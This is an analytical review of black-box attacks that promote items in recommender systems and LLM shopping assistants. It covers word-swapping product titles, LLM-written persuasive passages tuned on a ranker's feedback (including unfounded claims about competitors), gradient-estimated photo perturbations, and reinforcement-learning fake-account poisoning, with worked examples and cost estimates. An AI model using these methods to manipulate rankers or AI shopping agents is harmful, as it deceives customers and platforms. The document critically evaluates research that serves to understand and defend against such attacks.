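The query counts printed for CoLLM, the fourth victim model, are unreliable. Every figure in its results table is identical to the corresponding figure for P5. The table gives CoLLM a starting prediction of 35.1% on sports goods, but another table in the same paper gives 57.8%. According to that second table, TextFooler raised CoLLM's average prediction from 57.8% to 65.6% on sports goods and from 38.4% to 57.6% on toys, but the table does not give the number of queries.

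Fine-tuning means training a model further on the data it will be used with, in this case purchases from the dataset under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models resist these attacks better, and most of their results for RecFormer support this. In ten of the twelve comparisons between RecFormer with and without fine-tuning, attacks on the fine-tuned version took more queries and gained the promoted items less exposure. The exceptions were PuncAttack and BertAttack on toys, which took slightly fewer queries against the fine-tuned version and produced almost the same gains against both.

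Fine-tuning the recommender reduced the attacks' gains much more than it increased the number of queries they needed. DeepWordBug's gain on sports goods fell from 427% to 220%, while its average query count rose from 38.6 to 40.1. The largest increase in queries for any attack was 16%. A platform would normally train a recommender on its own customers' behaviour, so the fine-tuned results better reflect what a seller would face. The gains after fine-tuning were still substantial. On a news dataset, TextFooler raised the average exposure of articles in fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.72% to 4.56%, using 101.7 queries per article.

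Zhang and colleagues also compared the 150 most popular items in each dataset with the 150 least popular. They report that popular items gain more exposure with fewer queries. The first part holds for all four attacks on all three datasets. The second fails on beauty products, where three of the four attacks needed more queries for popular items:

| Attack on beauty products | Queries, popular items | Queries, unpopular items |
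|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| PuncAttack | 94.7 | 68.5 |
| TextFooler | 151.4 | 110.3 |
| BertAttack | 211.8 | 171.0 |

Based on the query formula, one possible explanation is title length. If the popular beauty products had longer titles, the attacker would have had more words to rank and replace, regardless of any effect of popularity. Comparing items with equally long titles would separate the effect of title length from that of popularity.

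The evidence is more discouraging for sellers of obscure products. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* applies the same four attacks to the five least popular items in each of three datasets. The victim is a newer LLM-based recommender, trained on data that include the altered titles. On beauty products, the targets started in 0.032% of top-50 lists. None of the attacks noticeably increased their exposure, and three reduced it.

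On books from Goodreads, exposure rose from zero to between 0.02% and 0.07%, and on games from Steam it rose from 0.08% to at most 0.13%. That is a handful of users in the book data and a few dozen in the games data, so differences between the attacks may be due to chance. Five targets per dataset are too few to support firm conclusions about obscure items in general, but the results suggest that the fourfold and fivefold gains on randomly chosen targets may not hold for items that almost nobody sees.

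### What one counted query contains

A count of 38.6 queries understates the access a seller would need, because each counted query in these experiments returned the average result for a random 10% of all users. That sample contained about 3,560 people in the sports data, 2,236 in the beauty data and 1,941 in the toy data. With RecFormer, the attacker had to know whether the target was in each person's top-50 list, so one counted query meant testing one new title and reading thousands of recommendation lists.

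By this calculation, DeepWordBug's 38.6 queries on sports goods come to about 137,000 reads per target item, and BertAttack's 141.7 come to about 504,000. Even the lowest total, for DeepWordBug on toys, is about 65,000. For P5 and TALLRec, each read would also have to return the model's predicted probability, which shopping sites do not normally display.

A seller could try to manage with fewer readers. Suppose they create 100 mock shoppers with histories typical of the sports data, where the average target starts with an exposure of 0.282%. The chance that the product appears on none of the 100 lists is

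$$(1 - 0.00282)^{100} \approx 0.75$$

Most of the time, the seller would start on the plateau, with no sign of whether an edit had helped. Even after DeepWordBug had finished and raised exposure to 1.488%, the product would still have about a 22% chance of appearing on none of the lists. The 3,560 users in the original experiment gave a much clearer signal, with roughly 10 appearances at the start and 53 at the end. A seller could choose mock shoppers who are more likely to be shown the product, but the search would favour titles that appeal to those shoppers and perhaps not to anyone else.

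Almost every counted query requires a change to the item's title. On a live platform, the seller would have to publish about 38 different titles for DeepWordBug on sports goods and about 141 for BertAttack. If the shop took a day to approve each one, the process would take more than five weeks for DeepWordBug and nearly five months for BertAttack. Because the attacker ranks words by removing them, some titles would be missing a word, and real customers would see a name such as "Foldable bedside reading" for a day. The recommender might also change in the meantime as it learns from new purchases, which would make the earlier measurements less useful.

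Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks need multiple queries and that querying large real-world recommenders is challenging. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* treats extensive querying as infeasible.

Newer experiments still do not fully reflect what a seller can do. Yang and colleagues assume a merchant who edits a product's text and learns only from the recommendations that the platform shows publicly. But for the character-level and word-level attacks, they use the 2024 study's code with its suggested settings, so the search that produces their examples gets far better feedback than such a merchant would.

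TextFooler changes "Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar" in the product's title to "Full Waist Beginning Electric Guitar", and BertAttack changes it to "Full gauge and Electric Guitar". The recommender ranks these versions higher, but customers might not prefer them, and the exposure figures don't show how many customers see the product and decide against it.

### Searching with a language model

AI shopping assistants make this kind of search easier. An assistant may give a language model a short list of products to rank for someone who wants, for example, a blender, instead of scoring thousands of items for each user. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a product's description to move it up such a ranking, using 729 target items in lists of seven to ten.

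One of the methods, TAP, is a search that uses feedback from the ranker. A language model writes three short passages that could go at the end of the product's description. The attacker tests each passage by having the ranker sort the list twice, with the products in a different random order each time, and takes the average of the two places. The language model then sees how each passage did and writes three variations on it. After every round the attacker keeps only the five best passages. The search ends after five rounds of variations, or earlier if the product reaches first place. The most it can cost is

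$$2 \times (3 + 9 + 4 \times 15) = 144 \text{ rankings}$$

The number of queries no longer depends on the length of the text, because the language model replaces the whole passage at once and the attacker has no words to rank. TAP tested 37 passages per product on average, which took 74 rankings. It moved 24% of the targets from a lower position into first place, compared with only 7% when the same language model wrote a single passage without feedback.

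The average combines very different results from the five datasets. TAP moved 49% of targets into first place in one collection of products, 39% in another, and none in a third that had 30 targets. The best method that made no queries to the ranker had a different language model rewrite the whole description, and it still moved 22% of targets into first place. TAP's lead over this method in average rank was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

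Testing each passage with only two rankings keeps the number of rankings low but makes it more likely that a passage will appear to succeed by luck. TAP's search ended with 61% of the targets in first place by its own measure. When Nimase and colleagues re-ranked those lists in ten new orders, 78% of those apparent successes were still first. Ten rankings per passage would have ruled out more of the false successes but required about 370 rankings for the same 37 passages.

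The passages that TAP finds can also add new claims to a description, unlike a typo or a synonym. For one blender, the text credits the brand with "a decade of culinary expertise" and compares the motor favourably with those of two named competitors. Neither claim is in the original description. The text reads much better than "Little ePople", but a seller who published it would be making factual claims that customers, competitors and regulators could check.

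Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report much higher success rates with a similar loop. They took lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and made the last product in each list the target. A language model drafts an argument or a customer-style review in favour of the target, and the attacker adds it to the product's text. The ranker then returns a new order, which is all the attacker sees. The language model revises the draft until the order is close enough to the desired one or the attempts run out.

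With the better of the two kinds of text for each case, the target reached first place about 80% of the time and the top three about 87% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without added text, it never reached the top five. These rates are from the end of the search, so they do not measure how quickly the attack worked or how much each further attempt helped.

The 80% and the 24% are not directly comparable because Nimase and colleagues targeted each product in turn and used the median place over ten shuffled orders, while Jin and colleagues always promoted the last product in the list. Test details like these can greatly affect the measured gain. When Nimase and colleagues re-scored the texts from an earlier attack with their own ranking prompt and shuffled orders, the average gain fell to a fifth of what the attack's original evaluation script had given.

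Jin and colleagues' comparison with older methods, including TAP, also favours their own method. They prepared the competing texts on a small open model and then transferred them to the commercial models, whereas their own loop received feedback directly from the commercial models. Part of its advantage may come from that feedback, which TAP could also use.

The cost of a text attack has changed less than the totals suggest:

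| Attack | Versions tested | Reads per version | Total reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug on RecFormer, sports goods | 38.6 | about 3,560 | about 137,000 |
| TextFooler on RecFormer, sports goods | 87.5 | about 3,560 | about 312,000 |
| TAP on short product lists | 37 | 2 | 74 |

TAP tests about as many versions of the text as DeepWordBug did, but it needs nearly 2,000 times fewer reads in total because the task is different. In the 2026 experiments, everyone who asks for a blender gets the same ranking, so the attacker does not need to average over users. The list has at most ten products, so the target's position is always visible and the attacker never has to search without feedback. If an assistant took each customer's purchase history into account, the attacker would again need to read many different lists.

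In the GEO-Bench experiments, the attacker sends the ranker a complete list that includes the altered description, so testing a passage does not require changing a live listing. A seller who could do this with a real assistant would need 74 reads and only one edit, to publish the winning text. If the assistant instead fetches descriptions from the shop, the seller has to publish each of the 37 passages before testing it.

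Both studies also start with the target already among the ten or fewer products that the language model sees. They therefore skip the most selective step, in which the shop's own search engine chooses those products from the whole catalogue. If the search engine leaves a product out, wording that influences only the language model will not help the seller.

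## Altering an item's image by estimating gradients

A seller who edits a photo can estimate which small changes would raise the item's score and make them all at once, instead of testing them one by one, as a seller would with replacement words. Cohen and colleagues' attack does this with a few hundred uploads per item. It works because much of the computation that turns a photo into a score is public.

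### From photo to score

The recommenders in Cohen and colleagues' experiments pass each photo through ResNet, a 50-layer image network trained on 1.2 million pictures. They discard the network's final output, a label such as "table lamp", and use the 2,048 numbers from the layer before it as the photo's feature vector. ResNet stays fixed while the recommender trains.

One of the two victim models, VBPR, adds the photo's contribution to what purchases alone predict. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, give its full formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

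$$s_{u,i} = b_{u,i} + \phi_u^T E f_i + \eta^T f_i$$

Here $b_{u,i}$ is the part of the score that does not depend on the photo, $f_i$ is the feature vector, $E$ is a learned matrix that condenses it, $\phi_u$ describes user $u$'s visual taste, and $\eta$ captures looks that appeal to everyone. DeepStyle, the other victim model, also uses the item's category.

An attacker who ignored this structure would have to search over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that even efficient pixel attacks on image classifiers need at least tens of thousands of requests. For a seller, each request would mean putting a new photo on the listing.

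### Splitting the gradient in two

The attacker wants the slope of the score $s$ with respect to every pixel of the photo $p$. For pixel $j$, the chain rule turns this slope into a sum over the 2,048 features, and each term in the sum has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j} = \sum_{k=1}^{2048} \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_j}$$

The attacker can calculate the second factor, the effect of the pixel on feature $k$, exactly and without any queries by running a copy of ResNet. Only the first factor, the effect of each feature on the score, depends on the hidden recommender, so there are 2,048 unknown slopes instead of hundreds of thousands.

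Measuring those slopes one feature at a time is not feasible, because every pixel affects all the features and can take only whole-number values. Standard estimators such as NES and SPSA have the same problem, since they need trial points at chosen positions in feature space. Cohen and colleagues instead make small random changes to the photo, calculate how each change shifts the features, then upload each altered photo and read the new score.

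Suppose the lamp's photo had only three pixels, A, B and C, and the image network produced two features. The seller finds on their own computer that brightening A by one level changes the features by +2 and +1. Brightening B changes them by −1 and +3, and brightening C by +1 and −1. The seller then uploads two altered photos and reads Ana's score after each.

| Photo | Change to A, B, C | Change in features | Score for Ana |
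|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.400 |
| First trial | +1, −1, 0 | +3, −2 | 0.414 |
| Second trial | +1, +1, +1 | +2, +3 | 0.405 |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the unknown slopes, the two trials give two equations:

$$3x_1 - 2x_2 = 0.014, \qquad 2x_1 + 3x_2 = 0.005$$

The solution is $x_1 = 0.004$ and $x_2 = -0.001$. The seller combines these slopes with the known effects of the pixels, which gives $2 \times 0.004 + 1 \times (-0.001) = 0.007$ for A, −0.007 for B and 0.005 for C. The seller therefore brightens A and C by one level and darkens B by one level, which raises the score to 0.419.

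The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's slope. At every step it moves each pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, which in the experiments was at most one level on a scale of 0 to 255:

$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial p^t}\right)$$

With 2,048 features, an exact solution would take 2,048 trial photos per step. Cohen and colleagues use far fewer, which leaves more unknowns than equations and so infinitely many solutions. From these they take the one whose squared slopes have the smallest sum, known as the minimum-norm solution. If the rows of $\Delta F$ are the changes in features and $\Delta s$ lists the changes in score, it is

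$$x = \Delta F^T(\Delta F\,\Delta F^T)^{-1}\Delta s$$

If the seller had uploaded only the first trial photo, this formula would have given slopes of about 0.0032 and −0.0022. Both are inaccurate, but they lead to the same signs for all three pixels and therefore to the same new photo. With only the second trial photo, the seller would have brightened A and B and darkened C, which lowers the score to 0.395. Using fewer trial photos saves edits but makes some steps go in a poor direction.

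If the shop ranks items without showing their scores, the attacker needs a substitute for the scores. Cohen and colleagues convert an item's rank $r$ among $N$ items into $s = 1 - r/N$. Suppose the lamp is 150th of 500 items for Ana, and the two trial photos move it to 136th and 145th. The substitute scores are 0.700, 0.728 and 0.710, so the changes are 0.028 and 0.010, twice the true ones. The slopes also double, but their signs stay the same.

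The conversion assumes that scores are evenly spaced over the small range that the trial photos cover. Cohen and colleagues also tried a normal distribution with its true spread, which no attacker would know, but assuming even spacing worked better. The method needs a ranking with many closely scored items. Among 455,412 clothing items, a tiny change in score can move an item past many others, but in a shop of 500 the item's rank may not change at all.

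### Results with 640 edits

In the main test, the attacker knows one person's purchase history, copies it into a mock account and tries to get a random item onto that person's recommendation list. Each attack used 32 trial photos per step for 20 steps, or 640 in total. Cohen and colleagues ran the test on 100 random pairs of users and items, almost none of which were hits before the attack. The table gives HR@20, with HR@1 in brackets.

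| What the attacker sees | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 91% (79%) | 83% (73%) | 60% (45%) | 66% (53%) |
| Scores | 58% (43%) | 52% (39%) | 27% (15%) | 29% (18%) |
| Full ranking | 53% (41%) | 54% (42%) | 27% (14%) | 29% (20%) |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% (23%) | 10% (10%) | 50% (47%) | 20% (20%) |

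The white-box attack uses the same update rule, so its advantage over the attack with visible scores comes from knowing the true gradient direction. If random changes to a photo moved its features equally in all directions, a gradient estimated from 32 trials would have a cosine of only about $\sqrt{32/2048} = 0.125$ with the true gradient. A 58% success rate is high for such a rough estimate.

Adding photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. The attack with visible ranks still put a random electronic product into the top 20 for 27% of pairs, so a platform cannot assume that an input that adds little accuracy is harmless.

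Cohen and colleagues do not explain why the partial view did so well against VBPR on electronics. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 50 hits and 27 in 100 pairs. The conversion from ranks to scores doesn't explain it either, because the attack with visible scores also reached only 27%. The partial view even produced slightly more first places than the white-box attack, which had perfect information.

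The procedure for the partial view may explain this. The attacker first creates a mock shopper who has bought a single item similar to the target, then alters the target's photo in several steps aimed at that shopper. The attacker continues until the target appears near the top of the list for a second mock shopper, who has the real person's history plus that one item. If these steps are in addition to the usual 20, this attack changes the photo more than the others do.

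Extra steps cannot fully explain the result, because the same procedure did worse than a full ranking on clothing. The hit ratios are almost the same for first place as for the top 20, so the target tends either to reach first place or to miss the top 20. We would expect this pattern if success depended entirely on the preliminary steps. It is unclear why those steps would succeed so much more often for VBPR on electronics.

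### Fewer edits or less damage

Each step adds noise to the photo, which limits how many the attacker can take. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect with SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. Beyond 20 steps, an unnatural texture appeared on the plain backgrounds that product photos often have, so they set 20 as the limit.

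Within that limit, an attacker can use edits to find better directions or to take more steps. With visible ranks, two settings reached a hit ratio of about 50% on clothing:

| Trial photos per step | Steps | Edits | Time at one edit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 512 | about 17 months |
| 16 | 15 | 240 | about 8 months |

The second setting needs fewer than half as many edits but nearly twice as many steps, which degrades the photo more. The main test, with 640 edits, achieved 53%, little more than either setting. With 64 trial photos per step, even items that began hundreds of thousands of places down reached the top for most of the targeted users within 20 steps, although items that started higher got there sooner. This depends on the attacker seeing the full ranking, which leaves no plateau.

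Using more trial photos does not always improve the attack. With 2,048 per step, which is enough for an exact solution, the attack did not raise the hit ratio at all. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the exact solution fits one random set of trial photos and does not generalise to others.

A small example shows how an exact solution can go wrong. Suppose the seller's second trial photo had changed the features by +3 and −1.9, almost the same as the first. The true score would be 0.4139, but if the shop cuts scores off after three decimals, the seller reads 0.413. The equations become

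$$3x_1 - 2x_2 = 0.014, \qquad 3x_1 - 1.9x_2 = 0.013$$

Their exact solution is $x_1 = -0.002$ and $x_2 = -0.01$. An error of less than 0.001 in one reading has given the first slope the wrong sign. Some combinations of the 2,048 random trial photos will be nearly redundant in this way, and an exact solution has to fit their errors too.

Measurement error probably matters more here than the choice of trial photos. VBPR's score is a linear function of the features, so any 2,048 independent trials would give the correct slopes if the scores were measured exactly. Cohen and colleagues ran this comparison with ranks, which are only an approximate substitute for scores.

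### Promoting an item to everyone

A seller usually wants to reach more than one person, so one version of the attack targets everyone who has bought a certain item, such as a particular shoe. The attacker needs one mock shopper who has bought only that item. This version reached a smaller share of its audience than the attack on known individuals, but a larger share than an attack on the whole customer base.

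To promote the item to the whole customer base, Cohen and colleagues created 200 mock shoppers, each with one random purchase. At first they altered the image for each mock shopper in turn. This failed because a change that raised the item's score for one shopper lowered it for many others. They then checked the item's position for all 200 before every step, ranked the shoppers from most to least likely to see the item, and targeted the one a quarter of the way down. This favours people the item could plausibly reach and leaves out the rest.

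These experiments used 64 trial photos per step. Over 20 steps, the ledger looks very different from that of the main test:

| Audience | Reads | Edits | Injected profiles | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known person | 660 | 660 | 1 | at least 1 |
| Everyone | 5,280 | 1,300 | 200 | at least 1 |

The edit count includes the updated photo after each step, which the published totals leave out. Re-reading the positions for all 200 mock shoppers accounts for 4,000 of the 5,280 reads. The waits are needed because VBPR learns a separate description of each user's taste, so a new account gets useful recommendations only after the shop updates the model.

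The attack may need more than 5,280 page requests. If the shop displays 100 items per page, finding an item in 4,000th place takes 40 requests. Edits would still take the most time, since making 1,300 of them at one a day would require more than three and a half years.

When the attacker could see only the top 1% of each ranking, the promoted item reached about 1.6% of all users, or around 2,000 of the 127,055 in the clothing data. An average item in a catalogue of that size appears in the top 20 for about six users, so the relative gain is very large, but more than 98% of users still never see the item on their list.

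### Later image attacks

Several later attacks make no queries to the victim. Chen and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows the recommender's image network. They group product photos by appearance, take the most popular item in the target's group, and alter the target's photo until its features resemble those of the popular item's photo. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then turns the result into a natural-looking photo.

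The gains were mostly small. On VBPR with beauty products, the targets' average exposure rose from 0.95% to 1.49% in top-5 lists, but only from 6.70% to 6.74% in top-20 lists. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, recommender and list length, the median relative increase was about 3%. These figures are far below the hit ratios that Cohen and colleagues achieved with hundreds of edits, although the audiences and catalogues differ too much for a direct comparison.

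Chen and colleagues object that Cohen and colleagues' attack needs a copy of each targeted user, whose full history a seller is unlikely to know. This criticism is fair for the main test, which has the highest success rates, but it does not apply to the attack on the whole customer base, where the mock shoppers' purchases are random.

Instead of querying the recommender, the attacker in *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of 10% of users to guide a diffusion model. For the ten least popular items in a men's clothing catalogue, the attack reached an HR@20 of 4.5% on VBPR, compared with 1.2% for the best of three older image attacks.

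On DVBPR, a recommender that trains its own image network, the same attack reached only 0.6%. On a second dataset, it reached 1.4% on VBPR and 0.8% on DVBPR, a smaller difference. A private image network would hinder Cohen and colleagues' method more, because the attacker could no longer calculate how pixels affect features.

*Visual Inception* measures how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker prepares images on a different public image network from the one the victim uses. The victim is a shopping assistant in a simulated shop. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on average when the networks matched and 68.8% when they differed, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can still often succeed.

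### Recommenders that read photos and text together

Current multimodal recommenders feed photos and text into the same language model. VIP5, for example, condenses each photo into a few tokens and processes them alongside the words. Its image network is public and fixed, so an attacker could still compute that network's part of the gradient locally. However, the model also processes the item's title and description, which may push the recommendation in the opposite direction from the altered photo.

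Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *C3H*, tried seven existing image attacks on VIP5, but not Cohen and colleagues' method. On a short-video dataset, their targets were nine items that started with no exposure. In one setting, the image attacks raised the items' exposure to between 15.8% and 18.5%, but an attack that only added random user behaviour raised it to 17.3%. Exposure that starts at zero can only rise, so much of the increase may reflect how Guan and colleagues chose the items, and the results are poor evidence that the image attacks worked.

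Editing both the text and the photo had a clearer effect. In the same setting, Guan and colleagues' own attack, which makes no queries, reached 27.3% with both, 18.2% with text alone and 16.2% with the photo alone. On beauty products, which have short titles, the photo mattered more than the text. The photo edits were ordinary crops and adjustments of brightness and contrast, so they would not add the background noise that limited Cohen and colleagues to 20 steps.

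AI agents that shop on a user's behalf give an attacker even less to measure. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), which alters photos and descriptions together, the attacker sees only the agent's final response. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested two black-box image attacks on models that look at product photos and choose one item. One matched a photo's features to a written prompt and worked no better than leaving the photo unaltered. The other used diffusion-generated photos and did about the same or worse.

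Cohen and colleagues' equations require a number that changes from one trial photo to the next. If the agent picks the same rival product every time, every entry in $\Delta s$ is zero, so the minimum-norm solution is also zero. The attacker has then used up the edits without learning which way to change any pixel.

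## Steering fake accounts with feedback from the recommender

A seller who injects fake purchases to promote a product can keep a few other fake accounts, called spy accounts, only to check whether the product now appears in their recommendations. When the seller uses the results to choose the next fake purchases, the attack is adaptive data poisoning.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the seller of the reading lamp has 20 spy accounts. In the first round, the seller injects three profiles that buy camping gear and the lamp, and the lamp then appears on two spies' lists. In the second round, the seller injects three profiles that buy novels and the lamp, and it appears on five lists. The reward for each round is the hit ratio among the spies:

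$$r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u \in S} h_u, \qquad h_u = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the target is in } u\text{'s top-}k\text{ list}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the set of spy accounts. The rewards are 0.10 and 0.25, so the seller's next fake customers would buy novels.

Reinforcement learning automates this decision. The attacker keeps a policy that gives each possible choice a probability, and adjusts it after every reward to favour the choices that led to higher rewards. Song and colleagues (2020) introduced *PoisonRec*, an early attack of this kind, and tested it on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets. Its policy arranges the choices in a binary tree, so picking one of 3,500 items takes about 12 two-way decisions.

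The example also shows why this kind of learning is difficult. A seller can restore an old title after a failed edit, but the camping profiles are still in the shop's records during the second round. Two spies already had the lamp on their lists, so the novels may have added only three. The attacks below use the total hit ratio as the reward, so a poor choice late in the attack can still earn a high reward. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defences, lists unstable learning and inefficient use of data among the weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks.

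### Copying customers from another platform

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces CopyAttack, which copies real users' histories from one platform into fake accounts on another. In one experiment, it drew on the histories of 93,702 users of the film site Flixster to attack a recommender trained on ratings by 19,267 MovieLens users.

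CopyAttack considers only histories that include the target film. It groups similar histories in a tree, so the policy can select one by making three choices, each among about 46 branches, instead of one choice among 93,702 people. A second policy then decides how much of the history to keep around the target film, from 10% to all of it.

The attacker has 50 spy accounts, copies up to 30 profiles and reads the spies' recommendation lists after every three copies, for at most ten rounds and 500 reads per target. For 50 films with fewer than ten ratings each, the average HR@20 rose from 3.8% to 26.0%. In a second experiment, with histories from Netflix and a larger MovieLens dataset, it rose from 4.6% to 27.0%.

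These hit ratios are much less impressive than they look because Fan and colleagues ranked each target against only 100 randomly chosen films to save computing time. A film in a random position would make the top 20 about 20% of the time, so the attack moved very obscure films to slightly better than average positions. In the full catalogue of 6,984 films, a typical hit would mean a place somewhere in the first 1,400 or so, and few users would scroll that far.

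The copied histories are also much longer than usual, averaging 695 films, while the average user in the MovieLens data has rated 23. People who have seen a very obscure film have often seen many others. An attacker who uses all 30 profiles adds about 20,900 ratings, almost 5% of the number already in the data, from fewer than 0.2% of the accounts. A budget that counts only profiles greatly understates this activity.

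The feedback is coarse. The hit ratio rose by an average of about 2.2 percentage points per round, or roughly one more spy seeing the film. With a three-level tree, the policy has about 2,160 small neural networks and only ten rewards to train them on. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they trained the policy over repeated runs, so 500 reads is best treated as a minimum.

### Choosing purchases with a knowledge graph

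Few sellers have another platform's customer records, but facts about products are often public. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts that connects, for example, two films with the same director. Its attack, KGAttack, starts each fake profile with the target item. At every step, it selects an item already in the profile and adds another within a few links of it in the graph.

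In the book data, this reduces the policy's options from the 14,114 books in the graph to 50 candidates at a time. Specifying one of the 50 takes 5.6 bits of information, compared with 13.8 bits for one of all the books.

The attacker again has 50 spies but can inject 75 profiles, with up to 16 items each in the film and book data. Reading the spies' lists after every three profiles gives 25 training episodes and 1,250 reads per target. Each reward has 51 possible values, from no spies to all 50, so the 25 rewards carry at most 142 bits of information for about 1,200 choices of items. The policy can therefore learn some general tendencies, such as which kinds of item help, but the feedback is too limited to determine each choice separately.

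Chen and colleagues took their spies from the real users in each dataset, whereas a seller would have to invent histories for them. The target was also more likely to appear in the spies' top-20 lists than it would be on a live site, because each list was chosen from only the target and 100 random items. On a live site with 3,532 films, the number in the experiments' film catalogue, an average film would be in only 0.57% of top-20 lists. There would be about a 75% chance that none of the 50 spies saw it, and a higher chance for an obscure film. In that case, the attack would start on the plateau, where the reward is zero whatever the fake accounts buy.

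### When knowledge replaces queries

Chen and colleagues' results let us separate the effect of the knowledge graph from that of the feedback. The table gives the average HR@20 for ten obscure targets in each dataset. The recommender under attack is PinSage, which bases its recommendations on a network of users and items.

| Attack | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
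| Target plus random items | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
| Target plus related items from the graph | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| Feedback without the graph (PoisonRec) | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| Feedback and the graph (KGAttack) | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

On books, using related items instead of random ones raised the hit ratio by 15.6 points with no reads. Feedback from 1,250 reads, without the graph, raised it by 22.4 points, so the graph's public facts alone produced about 70% as much gain. On music they produced only 20% as much, and on films the related items did worse than random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the film graph, which is much larger, contains too many loosely relevant connections.

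An attacker who already had feedback gained only 6.2 points from the graph on films, 1.0 on music and 0.4 on books. With ten targets per dataset, the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tested KGAttack without the restriction to related items, which lowered its hit ratio on films to 62.8%. However, all six figures for this version are identical to those for another attack, PoisonRec with a knowledge graph added. One set may be a copying error, so the comparison is weak evidence that the restriction helps.

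Histories from another platform made a larger difference. A follow-up by Fan, Zhao and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles*, compared CopyAttack with a reinforcement-learning attack modelled on PoisonRec. The PoisonRec-style attack had the same spies, profiles and rounds but no outside data. The follow-up also tested copying random histories that included the target, without feedback. The table shows the best result for these random copies among three fixed lengths.

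| HR@20 | Films, Flixster histories | Films, Netflix histories | Books, Amazon histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.8% | 4.6% | 17.8% |
| Feedback only | 4.9% | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Copied histories only | 17.7% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| Both (CopyAttack) | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

The books column is the fairest comparison because the fake profiles in each attack averaged 10 or 11 items. In the first films column, profiles had 100 items in the attack without outside data and 695 in CopyAttack. On books, feedback alone added 1.2 points and copied histories alone added 5.9, but together they added 11.5. Outside data can therefore make feedback more useful as well as replace it. Adding a surrogate model trained on the other platform's data raised the result to 32.9%.

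In one ablation, feedback from the recommender was of little use without the right starting knowledge. Fan and colleagues let CopyAttack choose from all the Flixster histories, including those without the target film, and removed the shortening step. The hit ratio stayed at 3.8%. Most of the histories did nothing to promote the target film, so the rewards gave CopyAttack almost nothing to learn from.

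Feedback alone worked far better in Chen and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because the budget was larger. They injected 75 profiles, equal to about 1.3% of the user base, into film data with 5,950 users. The Flixster experiment used 30 profiles among 19,267 users. Chen's attacker also received 25 rewards instead of ten.

### Waiting for each reward

PinSage was a convenient target because it responds to new purchases without retraining, whereas poisoning usually works only after a recommender is retrained. It describes a user or an item by combining information from its neighbours in the network, so a fake purchase changes the neighbourhood immediately, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Fan and colleagues note that such recommenders suit services like news, where users' latest clicks matter.

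Other recommenders learn a fixed description of each user and item from past data, so reading the spies' lists again before the next retraining gives the seller the same answer as before. If the attacker has $S$ spies and injects $P$ profiles in batches of $N$, and the platform takes time $D$ to retrain, the cost is

$$\text{reads} = S\,\frac{P}{N}, \qquad \text{waiting time} = D\,\frac{P}{N}$$

For the two attacks on film data, the full budgets come to:

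| | CopyAttack | KGAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Spy accounts | 50 | 50 |
| Injected profiles | 30 | 75 |
| False interactions | about 20,900 | about 1,200 |
| Reads | 500 | 1,250 |
| Time with daily retraining | 10 days | 25 days |
| Time with weekly retraining | 10 weeks | 25 weeks |

Reading recommendation lists is a small part of the attack. Each spy account in KGAttack loads only 25 lists in total, which a person could do in a few minutes. If the recommender were retrained weekly, those loads would be spread over nearly six months.

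The attacker can save time by injecting larger batches. With 15 profiles per batch, KGAttack would need only five rounds and 250 reads, but the policy would have only five rewards to learn from. If the attacker injected all 75 profiles at once, there would be no later round to use the feedback in.

Chen and colleagues also attacked two recommenders that do retrain, NeuMF and KGCN, and KGAttack beat nearly all the alternatives on both. They used small versions of the models and trained them for 5 to 20 passes over the data, so each wait for retraining was short. These tests show that the method can promote items on a retrained model, but they give little evidence of whether it could do so on a platform's schedule.

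Fan and colleagues call the retraining version infeasible because an outsider doesn't know when the platform updates its model. They recommend it for companies testing their own systems. "Infeasible" may be too strong, since a seller could read the spies' lists every day and watch for a change. If the platform retrained weekly, daily reading would raise KGAttack's reads from 1,250 to 8,750. It would also be unreliable, because lists change for many reasons, and a seller who mistook an ordinary change for a retraining would reward the wrong choices.

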